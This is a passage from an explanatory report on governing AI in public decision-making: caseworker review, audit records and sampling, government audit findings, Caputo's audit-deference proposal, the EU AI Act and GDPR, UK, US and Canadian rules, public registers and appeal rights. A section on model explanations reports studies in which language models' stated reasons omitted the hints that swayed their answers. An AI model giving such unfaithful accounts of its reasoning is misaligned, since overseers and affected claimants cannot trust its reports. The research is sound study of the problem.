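Regular errors may also keep people alert. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, found that those who worked with low-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. Most of this effect came from more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint performance may require a worse tool. A public office could hardly justify buying one, but planted errors might keep its staff just as attentive without harming claimants.

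Managers should monitor how often reviewers override the system. A rate near zero is a warning unless the system is almost never wrong, but the rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers improve the results. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 yes-or-no proposals, 100 of which are wrong, and each overrides 80. If the first is right in 80% of her overrides, she corrects 64 errors and adds 16, which leaves 52. If the second is right in only 40%, she corrects 32 and adds 48, which leaves 116. For yes-or-no decisions, overriding reduces errors only when the reviewer is right in more than half of her overrides. An experienced panel should therefore recheck a sample of both overrides and acceptances.

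Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree without being penalised for it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that people may treat a recommendation as the default and so be reluctant to depart from it. For example, a judge may hesitate to release someone whom a tool has rated as high-risk, because the rating will look damning if the person commits a crime. The same pressure can encourage leniency. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One plausible reason is that judges get less of the blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation.

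Some agencies require reviewers to give written reasons only when they override the system. This discourages careless overrides, which Angelova and colleagues found to be common, but it also makes agreeing with the system the quickest way to get through cases. Agencies could also ask for a short reason in a random share of acceptances, and judge reviewers by how often they are right, whether they accept or override.

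## Records and audit: how a decision can be reconstructed and tested

A caseworker's written reason for accepting a proposal is of little use to a tribunal unless the office has also kept the proposal and the file behind it. Auditability means leaving records from which an outsider can reconstruct and test a decision or a system. Outsiders reconstruct a decision to work out how the office treated one person, and test a system to measure how often it goes wrong and for whom. An office might know its error rate but still be unable to tell a claimant why it refused her.

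### Reconstructing one refusal

Suppose the benefits office refuses a woman's claim for housing benefit on 3 March because she has more than £16,000 in savings. Her account holds £18,000, but £10,000 of that is compensation for an injury, which the rules ignore for a year. A language model read her documents, looked up the guidance and drafted the refusal, and a caseworker approved it. By the time she appeals in October, the supplier has replaced the model and the office has rewritten its guidance.

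| Record | What it would show in her case | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Her bank statement, and a letter explaining the £10,000 | Did the office have her explanation when it refused her? |
| Sources retrieved | The guidance page on savings, but not the one on compensation | Did the model have the rule that would have helped her? |
| Instructions | A prompt to propose refusal above £16,000, with no exceptions | Did the mistake begin with the model or with the staff who wrote the prompt? |
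| Model version and settings | The version in use on 3 March | Would a rerun in October test the same system? |
| Output | A draft that mentioned the compensation | Did the model pick up her explanation? |
| Human edits | The caseworker deleted that sentence | Did the reviewer improve the draft or make it worse? |
| Reasons | The caseworker's note: "Savings over limit" | Did she consider the exception? |
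| Responsible official | The caseworker's name and her authority to refuse | Whom can the tribunal question? |

If the office had kept only the bank statement and the two letters, the tribunal could still overturn the refusal, because those documents are enough to show that it was wrong. But nobody could find out that the prompt left out the exception, or that this omission may have led the office to refuse hundreds of other people.

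Software should save these records automatically when the office makes the decision, because an account written after a complaint tends to favour its author. Storage is cheap, and 10,000 claims at two megabytes each would fit on a phone. The bigger drawback is the loss of privacy, since the office would keep people's bank statements for longer. It can limit this by deleting them on a fixed date after the appeal period ends. The office needs a similar record of every step an AI agent takes, including the permission the agent used.

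Rerunning the claim is no substitute for keeping the original output. Language models usually choose among likely words partly at random, so even the same version may produce a different draft the second time.

### Why a model's reasons may not be the cause of its answer

An office might try to save the caseworker's time by having the model write the reasons too. But nothing checks a language model's explanation against the calculations that led to the refusal, so it may be accurate, or it may only resemble what people write about refusals. Caputo calls explanations that don't match the real causes of a decision "hallucinated rationales" and warns that agencies and courts may believe them.

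A language model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards wrong answers, for instance by adding a user's guess to the question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the models' explanations almost never mentioned the guess. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, a model that reasons in writing before it answers mentioned such hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used them. Both tests used models that are now old, so the rates may have changed.

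An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If a draft gives a missing payslip as the reason for a refusal, she can add the payslip, change nothing else and run the claim through the model 20 times. If the model still proposes refusal 19 times, the missing payslip did not decide the claim, at least not by itself. Caputo suggests a similar test, which checks the stated reason against the system's behaviour in comparable cases. Either check works only if somebody has kept the original version of the model.

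Officials' explanations can be unreliable too. Caputo cites a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgements. A tribunal can at least question a caseworker, but it can't test her by having her decide the same claim 20 times with one fact changed.

### Chat logs as public records

Officials also use chatbots informally, and those conversations may shape a decision without reaching the case file. In January 2025 the magazine New Scientist asked the British government for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused on 11 February in *FOI2025-00038* (2025). It did so because the history would include both personal and official conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could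 cover use of AI tools* (2025).

A narrower request, dated the same day, covered only what Kyle had asked as secretary of state. The government released those prompts and answers, which were harmless, a month later in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00120* (2025). City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reported that he had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter" meant.

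The release set no binding precedent, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in most of the UK, has since taken the same position. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the law covers AI output that staff produce for work, along with the prompts. If a chatbot stores past conversations, the public body must search any that a request covers, and should move official material into its own records system. It cannot withhold a chatbot's answer just because the answer is wrong.

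These rules help only when a record exists. In April 2025, government departments said they did not keep the prompts that thousands of civil servants had typed into Redbox, the civil service's own chatbot, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). The public therefore could not read what a minister's officials had asked Redbox, although it could read the minister's own questions to a commercial chatbot.

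Freedom of information law generally doesn't oblige officials to create records, so an agency could avoid scrutiny by choosing software that deletes everything. Keeping every prompt for ever would also do harm, because ministers and officials might stop asking basic questions they should ask, such as what antimatter is. A sensible compromise would be to keep a conversation whenever its output goes into a decision, a letter or advice to a minister.

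### Testing the whole system

An auditor rarely has time to check every decision, so she draws a random sample. If 1% of decisions are wrong, each one she draws has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all *n* are right is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, she needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She therefore needs 299 cases. If only 0.1% of decisions were wrong, she would need 2,995. If she finds no errors in 299 cases, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If she finds one error, she learns much less about the rate and needs a larger sample to estimate it. For example, ten errors in 1,000 cases would put the rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%.

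The calculation assumes that she recognises every error. If she misses three in ten, she needs 427 cases instead of 299. She also has to sample from all decisions, including those nobody appealed, because people who appeal are unlikely to be typical.

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose the office decides 100,000 claims a year, including 5,000 from people who needed an interpreter. It gets 12% of those 5,000 wrong but only 1% of the rest, so the overall error rate is 1.55%. A random sample of 299 claims would include about 15 from people who needed an interpreter, with perhaps two errors among them, too few to stand out. If the auditor sampled 200 claims from that group, she would expect to find 24 errors and could estimate the group's error rate at between about 8% and 17%. She can do this only if the office recorded who needed an interpreter.

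Ontario's government is introducing facial recognition to check people's identity before they use online services. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised the supplier's test because the sample was too small and did not represent the province's population. Some groups might therefore face more rejections or delays without anyone having predicted it.

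Test results also go out of date when the system changes. The office can keep a set of closed claims with agreed answers and run each new version on them. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 2,000 claims wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. The new version may have fixed 60 errors and introduced 40. If all 40 are claims by self-employed people, the office has made its service worse for them. It should check each decision that changed, as well as the total number of errors. It should also run the old version twice to learn how many decisions change by chance, and keep some test claims secret so that the supplier can't tune the model to them.

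Finally, the auditor must be independent of the people she audits. She should choose the sample herself from a complete list of decisions and be able to publish the result without the agency's permission. The specialists who checked the 203 asylum summaries worked for the Home Office, which runs the tool.

Auditors now use AI too. In its AI strategy, the US Government Accountability Office promises to hold itself to the same standards as the agencies it audits and warns that AI cannot replace first-hand evidence (GAO 2026). An auditor who used the same model as the agency might miss the same errors.

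### What audit offices found in 2025 and 2026

Audit offices have begun to examine government AI, so far mostly checking whether agencies manage it properly. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported on the country's tax office, which had 43 AI models of its own in use. For 74% of them, the tax office had not completed the ethics assessments that its own rules required. The auditors also found no evidence that it continued to monitor the performance of any of its 14 most recently deployed models. They recommended that the tax office set requirements for reproducing and auditing its models' results, and it agreed.

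Gaps of this kind were common in Australia. By mid-2024, 56 national bodies were using AI, and at least 20 had no policy for it, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies ramp up AI but no policies in place*. In New South Wales, state auditors examined ten agencies with significant AI use. All ten kept a list of their AI systems, but IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that only four recorded which ones they had formally assessed.

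In September 2026, a second national audit, by the Australian National Audit Office, examined a model that Australia's health department had used from July 2024 to December 2025 to find doctors and other providers who might be making false or incorrect claims. The audit found that the department had not properly assessed the legal, ethical or privacy risks before using it. The model helped to identify eight potential cases, worth an estimated A$5.2 million, but the department stopped using it because staff could not check the volume of possible cases it produced. The department did not weigh the costs and benefits of stopping, although a review had put the yearly cost of non-compliance at A$1.5 billion to A$3 billion.

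The Auditor General of Ontario found that the province's purchasing process had not filtered out weak products. The province approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and write the doctor's notes. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reported that, in simulated appointments, nine of the 20 products invented information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The auditor also found that the province had approved 11 of the suppliers even though they had provided none of the outside audit reports or security certificates it required.

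The same audit shows how incomplete an agency's records may be. Between April and August 2025, 94% of Ontario officials' use of generative AI websites was on sites the government had not approved. An office can't log conversations on these sites if it doesn't know about them.

In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from past AI purchases and apply them to new ones. Lyskawa's *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (2026) reports that agencies were not doing this systematically, despite White House guidance. GAO also found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently disclosed its uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*.

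The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), advises the committees that oversee risk inside public bodies to ask whether staff rely too much on automation, whether the organisation is losing institutional knowledge, and whether junior staff can still learn the job. These are close to the losses that Šucha fears. The guide also warns that outside evidence does not yet support promises of large financial savings, because a few minutes saved on scattered tasks rarely add up to useful time. *The NAO's AI Strategy* promises independent checks on public bodies' use of AI.

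Auditors can more easily check whether an agency has completed an ethics form than whether it treated people correctly. Australia's Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, acknowledged in the 2025 report that her office still had to build the skills to test how AI tools work in practice, and would concentrate on governance until then. The audits are therefore good evidence that agencies have neglected their own rules, but much weaker evidence of how many wrong decisions resulted.

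### Caputo's proposal

Caputo wants to give agencies a stronger reason to test their systems, and to make the results useful to courts. He starts from the capability-accountability trap, in which the expertise government needs also makes government hard to scrutinise.

Caputo traces the trap back to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Judges could not tell whether a freight rate was economically sound, so they came to check whether the commission had held a hearing and had evidence on record. Later generations added more procedure for the same reason. Agencies learned to write enormous files that would survive a lawsuit, and the files became too complicated for most people to use. He thinks the Supreme Court is now responding by moving power to people the public can identify, such as the president, which sacrifices expertise. He would rather make expert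 decisions easier to understand.

Under his first reform, an agency would compile a Model and System Dossier for any AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system, unlike the records in the earlier table, which describe one decision.

| Part of the dossier | What the benefits office would have to set out |
|---|---|
| Identity and role | What the system does, who reviews its output, and how often they change it |
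| Data | Where the data came from, and any known gaps |
| Performance | Error rates, including rates for different groups |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, and why the office went ahead if it could not fix a weakness |
| Monitoring | How the office will notice a decline, and what result would trigger a review |
| Explanations | What it can reconstruct about a single decision, and how far to trust that |
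| Change log | Every significant change to the model or its data, with the reason |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system, who may change it, and who deals with problems |
| Supplier terms | Rights to audit the system and change supplier, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a longer dossier than one that sorts the post. The dossier would become part of the official record of an agency's action, so people could go to court if a test was missing or inadequate.

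The second reform covers model updates, which can change who gets a benefit even when the rules stay the same. Caputo would require an agency to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the effects it expects whenever a change is "material". That would depend on whether the change alters the results, the factors that drive them, the treatment of particular groups or the basic design of the system. If the new version in effect applied a different rule, the agency would have to follow the usual legal process for amending a rule.

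For example, the benefits office might decide in advance that a change of two percentage points in the refusal rate is material. A new version that raised refusals from 20% to 26% would then require notice. Four updates that each added 1.5 points would also raise refusals to 26%, but none would require notice if the office compared each one only with the version before it. The office should therefore compare each update with the last version it announced.

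Caputo calls his third reform "deference to audit". US courts have often accepted an agency's technical judgement because its staff are experts. Under Caputo's proposal, a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed. An agency without a proper audit would face a more sceptical judge.

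Units inside each agency would carry out the audits, as would outside bodies such as GAO and a central office that concentrates on the systems with the most serious effects. If a court found a fault, it could order the agency to repair the system without cancelling every decision that involved it, since cancelling them all might leave millions of people waiting. Suppliers could show trade secrets to the court and the challenger's experts in confidence. Caputo thinks a system should not decide anything that affects people's rights if nobody outside the supplier is allowed to evaluate it.

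### How AI could make government easier to inspect

Caputo also proposes several ways in which AI could help the people who oversee government or deal with it:

- A claimant who now gets a standard refusal letter could get a specific one, which names the evidence she lacked and explains how to appeal.
- A member of Congress could ask which assumptions a new rule depends on, and how its estimated benefits would change if officials valued future harms differently.
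- A resident could ask a chatbot how a proposed rule would affect her, and get an answer with links to the official record.
- A second AI system could check every decision and pass the doubtful ones to a person, where auditors now have to rely on samples.

Correcting a shared model would also change every later case, whereas overturning one official's decision does little for anyone else. Caputo expects the biggest gains in routine cases with clear criteria, like most benefits claims. He sees more risk when a decision depends on values, such as how to weigh privacy against security, because officials could pass off a political choice as a technical result. He proposes these tools but does not report a trial of them. An agency would control the chatbot that explained its rules and might design it to dwell on the rules' benefits, so Caputo proposes that an outside body check samples of its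 answers.

Freedom of information is an early example of what happens when scrutiny becomes easier. AI helps people write requests, but the ICO says officials report that the results can be long, repetitive and unclear about what the person wants. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) quotes Scotland's information commissioner, David Hamilton, describing unprecedented numbers of requests, for several reasons. The ICO also suggests that public bodies could use AI to search their records and publish popular documents before anyone asks. If they don't, citizens may have to wait longer for answers, even as it becomes easier to ask.

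### Where audits could fail

Caputo says his proposal succeeds only if the effort of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what government does. This is plausible for large numbers of similar cases. If experts need 2,000 hours to agree on the answers to a set of test claims, that is 12 minutes a claim for an office that decides 10,000 claims, and about seven seconds a claim for one that decides a million. But the saving shrinks if each new rule or model needs a new test set. Caputo accepts that the dossier would then be one more layer of paperwork.

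Agencies may also produce the paperwork without doing the work behind it. Australia's tax office mostly didn't follow its own ethics framework, and Ontario approved suppliers who had not sent the documents it asked for. Under Caputo's scheme, such gaps would weaken an agency's position in court, which is an improvement. But the scheme would also encourage agencies to write dossiers for judges, which he criticises them for doing already. Auditors are a better safeguard when they rerun the tests themselves than when they only read about them.

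Few auditors can do that yet. Australia's national auditor says it lacks the capability for now, and the National Audit Office describes an imbalance between large technology companies and the officials who buy from them. Until auditors have the skills and the contractual right to run a supplier's model, courts would defer to audits that mostly examine documents. Independence is also a problem. Caputo suggests the White House budget office as one possible place for the central reviewers, who would then work for the same president as the agencies they check.

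The most serious objection is that a good audit doesn't protect the individuals whose cases were decided wrongly. If the benefits office passes an audit with an error rate of 1%, the woman with the compensation payment is still in that 1%, and the audit is no evidence that her refusal was right. Abiri argues that accuracy alone doesn't give people grounds to accept a decision, and that they also need reasons they can understand and an impartial review. The court's presumption should therefore cover the system's general reliability and never the facts of one claim.

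Her case could also improve the next audit. Once the tribunal knew that the prompt left out the compensation rule, an auditor could search the stored records for every other refusal that used the same prompt and involved a compensation payment. A random sample of 299 claims might easily have included no such refusals.

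## Legal duties, public registers and the right to contest

The woman with the compensation payment can get her refusal corrected only if she learns how the office reached it and can take it to someone who can change it. Several legal systems now give her a right to part of this, but how much usually depends on what kind of tool the office used and how much a person was involved in the decision.

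### The European Union's AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation, apply only to "high-risk" systems, including those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Suppliers must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. An agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

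Before first using an AI system, a public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment covers the process in which officials will use the system, the people it will affect, the harm they might suffer and how they can complain. The body must also register its use in an EU database. Anyone seriously harmed by a resulting decision may ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

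Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for benefits, asylum, policing and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for suppliers to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard had been published by then.

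Public bodies have even longer for systems they already use. If the benefits office introduces a scoring system in November 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the supplier significantly changes the design before that deadline. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff. Agencies must still take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

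The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on the database and the right to an explanation are outside those sections, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the definition of a high-risk system, so a claimant who demanded an explanation today would probably not get one under the Act.

### When a score counts as a decision

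Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU rule, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises, all of which require safeguards.

Agencies could seemingly avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official press a button at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the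 case, a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The bank could not explain the score to the woman, and without the ruling SCHUFA would not have had to explain it either.

Suppose caseworkers at the benefits office refuse 98 of every 100 claims that the model flags. A claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision. Her argument is weak if caseworkers clear six out of seven flagged claims, as they should with the fraud model described earlier. The court did not set a percentage, but under its test an office's override records could become evidence against it. The test is harder to apply to a summary, because a summary can strongly influence an official without recommending a decision.

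### Britain, the United States and Canada

Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most such decisions, provided they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and give them access to a human. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

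The Act does not fully define "meaningful" involvement. Organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Approving a case every 14 seconds would probably not qualify under any serious test. But once an official's involvement is meaningful, the special safeguards no longer apply, even if she relied on a bad summary. The Home Office's asylum tools appear to fall outside these safeguards for that reason, although the general duties discussed in the lawyers' opinion still apply.

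In the United States, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a serious decision, even if a person oversees the system. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

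The signs of compliance in 2026 are mixed. Agencies have labelled 445 uses as high-impact, about 12% of the federal inventory, but the label does not prove that anyone ran the tests. The Small Business Administration's inconsistent reporting and the shortage of reviewers that an agriculture official described also raise doubts. The memorandum is weaker than a statute because a president can withdraw it and a claimant generally cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.

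Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, covers tools that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. An agency must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate count that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. That share is very low, but it is not a compliance rate, because the directive does not require an assessment for every tool.

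The Council of Europe opened its treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, to enter into force. Unusually, it protects institutions as well as individuals. Countries that join must try to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions, but each country decides how this applies to a public body such as a benefits office.

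### What falls between the rules

The imaginary benefits office's risk score and its one-page summaries would receive very different treatment under these rules.

| Rules | What triggers the main duties | The risk score | The one-page summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A listed high-risk use | Covered from December 2027 | Probably exempt |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision | Covered if officials draw strongly on it | Probably not covered |
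| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | Covered if the caseworker's part is a formality | Covered only in the same case |
| US memorandum | Output that is a principal basis for the decision | Depends on how caseworkers use it | Depends on how caseworkers use it |
| Canadian directive | A tool that assists or replaces an official's judgement | Covered | Arguably covered |

The entries for the AI Act rely on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission put out for consultation in May. Under the draft, a system that flags benefit claims for investigation is high-risk even if a person then decides whether there was fraud, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. But the draft exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a benefits case handler, because it only summarises and the handler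 "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding.

The exemption therefore relies, like the Home Office's asylum tools, on a promise that officials will read the record as well as the summary. Suppliers decide whether their own system qualifies. They must still list an exempt system in the EU database, but because of the Omnibus, the entry no longer includes a short summary of their grounds. A national authority can ask for the full assessment, but a claimant can see only which exemption the supplier relied on.

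The European Commission has partly anticipated the problem of combined tools. Its draft treats several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision. The rule also applies to groups of AI agents, and it stops a supplier from avoiding regulation by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. It works less well when an office buys three tools from three suppliers over three years, because each supplier classifies its own system before selling it and may not know that the others exist.

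The American test has a similar weakness. If a score, a summary and a suggested reply each push a caseworker towards refusing a claim, each supplier could argue that its tool was not a principal basis for the decision. None of these rules directly requires an agency to check whether its staff could still decide claims without the tools.

Some older software also falls outside the AI Act. The Act does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably would not have applied to Robodebt's averaging. GDPR's Article 22 would be more useful against such a scheme, because it applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI.

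A public body could close much of the gap by assessing each decision process as a whole. The benefits office would write one assessment for housing benefit claims, list every tool used on them, and revise the assessment whenever it added a tool. The EU's rights assessment already requires a description of the process, so an agency could do this within the existing rules. *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for Open Rights Group (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), proposes sunset clauses, under which permission to use a system that poses a high risk to human rights would expire. If the permissions for all of an office's tools expired on the same day, someone would have to consider the tools together.

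### What a public register can show

A public register is a published list of the AI systems that government bodies use. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025, and Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries. They counted the answers in fields such as users, suppliers and status, and coded the descriptions for information about the technology, the administrative process and officials' own judgement. The counts are firmer evidence than the interpretations, because one researcher did the first round of coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion without measuring how often independent coders would agree.

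| What the register contained | Count or share |
|---|---|
| Organisations with at least one entry | 42, of more than 200 |
| Systems meant mainly for government employees | 86% |
| Systems that use personal information | 21% |
| Entries that do not specify their data | 24% |
| Systems in development | 44% |
| Systems in operation | 39% |
| Systems developed in-house | 43% |
| Systems from outside suppliers | 38% |

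A tool that only employees use can still affect the public, so the figure of 86% is less reassuring than it may sound. Border officers use Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. A traveller cannot tell from its entry whether a flag is a hint or triggers a mandatory check, which is the first thing they would need to know.

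Das and colleagues found that entries rarely described how staff learn to use a system, how they should handle its errors, or how free they are to disagree with it. They argue that such a register presents AI as reliable equipment instead of as part of a decision that people can challenge. This is fair criticism of the register, but the study examined only what agencies wrote, so it does not show that the training is missing.

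Chinook, a tool that helps immigration officers process visa and permit applications, is also missing from the register, at least under that name. The immigration department has maintained that Chinook does not use AI. It may be right, but applicants affected by Chinook have the same interest in knowing about it either way. A register of tools that influence decisions would serve them better than one limited to AI.

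Still, nobody could have done the study without the register. It showed, for example, that Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems, which matters to anyone worried about dependence on one company. Critics can also object to the 44% of systems still in development before officials start using them.

Britain's register has grown slowly. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, though departments have added more since. Mackenzie-Gray Scott puts the number of public-sector AI contracts at over 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion. Many of these contracts will not need a record, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the government seems to buy AI much faster than it discloses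 it.

National security creates further gaps. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and it puts entries for high-risk police, asylum and border systems in a non-public part of the database. The American memorandum and the Canadian directive also exclude national security systems. Some secrecy about exact criteria is reasonable, as it is for fraud models. But Canada's entry for Fuzzy Search suggests that a government can disclose a border tool's existence and purpose without revealing how to evade it. If even that is too sensitive, an inspector with security clearance could hold the full list and publish the number of systems on it.

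### What a person needs to contest a decision

The first requirement is notice, because people cannot challenge the use of a tool they do not know about. Asylum claimants in Britain are in that position now. A useful notice would tell the woman with the compensation payment that a model had drafted her refusal, and how and by what date she could challenge it. A general statement on the office's website that it "may use AI" would be almost useless to her.

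She also needs the material behind the decision, including the original documents, any summary the caseworker read and any score. If she had the summary, she could see in a minute that it wrongly left out her compensation. The office may need to remove other people's data or an investigator's leads, but it has no such reason to withhold her own bank statement or the summary of it.

The reasons for a decision have to be specific enough to answer. A claimant can dispute "we counted the £10,000 paid on 12 January as savings" more easily than "savings over limit". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would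 not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person affected may see.

American courts have reached similar results through the constitutional right to due process. Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities using a formula that it at first treated as a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge found that the formula was unreliable and that the people affected had no fair way to challenge it.

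Finally, she needs a reviewer who can decide afresh by looking at the facts again, accepting new evidence and replacing the decision. In Britain, the tribunal that hears benefits appeals can do this. A court on judicial review usually considers only whether the decision was lawful and, if it wasn't, sends the case back to the same department. A reviewer who relies on the same AI summary instead of the original file isn't deciding afresh either.

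Even good appeal rights correct only some mistakes. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 1,000 people. 80% read the letter, half of those can tell from the reasons what went wrong, 40% of those appeal, and the reviewer corrects the decision in 75% of appeals. Only 120 people would then get the right decision. If better letters helped 90% of readers to spot the mistake, the number would rise to 216, but 784 people would still have a wrong decision. For this reason, Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that individuals should not bear the burden of finding faulty systems, and proposes regular audits, compulsory incident reports and an independent regulator answerable to Parliament.

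### How people react to the risks

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested whether faster services make people trust AI in public offices, as governments might hope. They recruited 1,198 people in the United Kingdom from an online panel and matched the sample to the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare and bail, and answered questions after each.

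Some descriptions had people doing the work. Others had AI doing routine tasks and stressed the benefits. The rest described the same benefits and added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on AI and lose its own skills, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

| What people read | Felt a loss of control (1 to 7) | Support for more or less AI |
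|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 4.14 | 45% wanted more |
| AI, with benefits only | About 4.5 | 23% wanted more |
| AI, with benefits and one risk | 5.36 to 5.43 | 66% to 71% wanted less |

Hearing only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but made people feel less in control. Adding any of the three risks lowered trust by a similar amount, to below the level for human officials. The drop from 45% to 23% is less dramatic than it looks, because people who had just read about a state that already used AI may have thought it was using enough.

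Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", in which early gains win support that fades as people learn about the risks. The experiment is good evidence that a warning changes people's answers immediately after they read it, but weaker evidence about how opinion will develop over years, when people will also have their own experience of faster or slower services. The descriptions of human officials included no matching paragraph about backlogs or prejudice, so some of the effect may come from reading any criticism of the state.

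The experiment did not test whether safeguards would help. A follow-up could describe the same risks along with a working right of appeal. If trust recovered, governments would have a practical reason to provide one. Surveys cited by Mackenzie-Gray Scott suggest that it might, including one in which 72% of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. If an agency responded to the findings by keeping quiet about the risks, people would learn of them from a scandal instead.

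### Does procedure slow services down?

Every notice, assessment and appeal takes staff time, so people on waiting lists wait longer. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time.

The draft guidelines give her some support. They classify a system that grants benefits as high-risk, just like one that refuses them. A wrong grant can hurt someone later if the office demands the money back, and Robodebt showed how harmful repayment demands can be. But a tool that only approved obvious cases quickly, and passed the rest to a caseworker, would help many people at little risk. It would still face much the same duties as a tool that cut people off.

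The US Supreme Court offered a more flexible approach in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). To decide what procedures fairness requires, a court weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely an error is and how far extra procedures would reduce that risk, and what those procedures would cost the government. The court there allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on.

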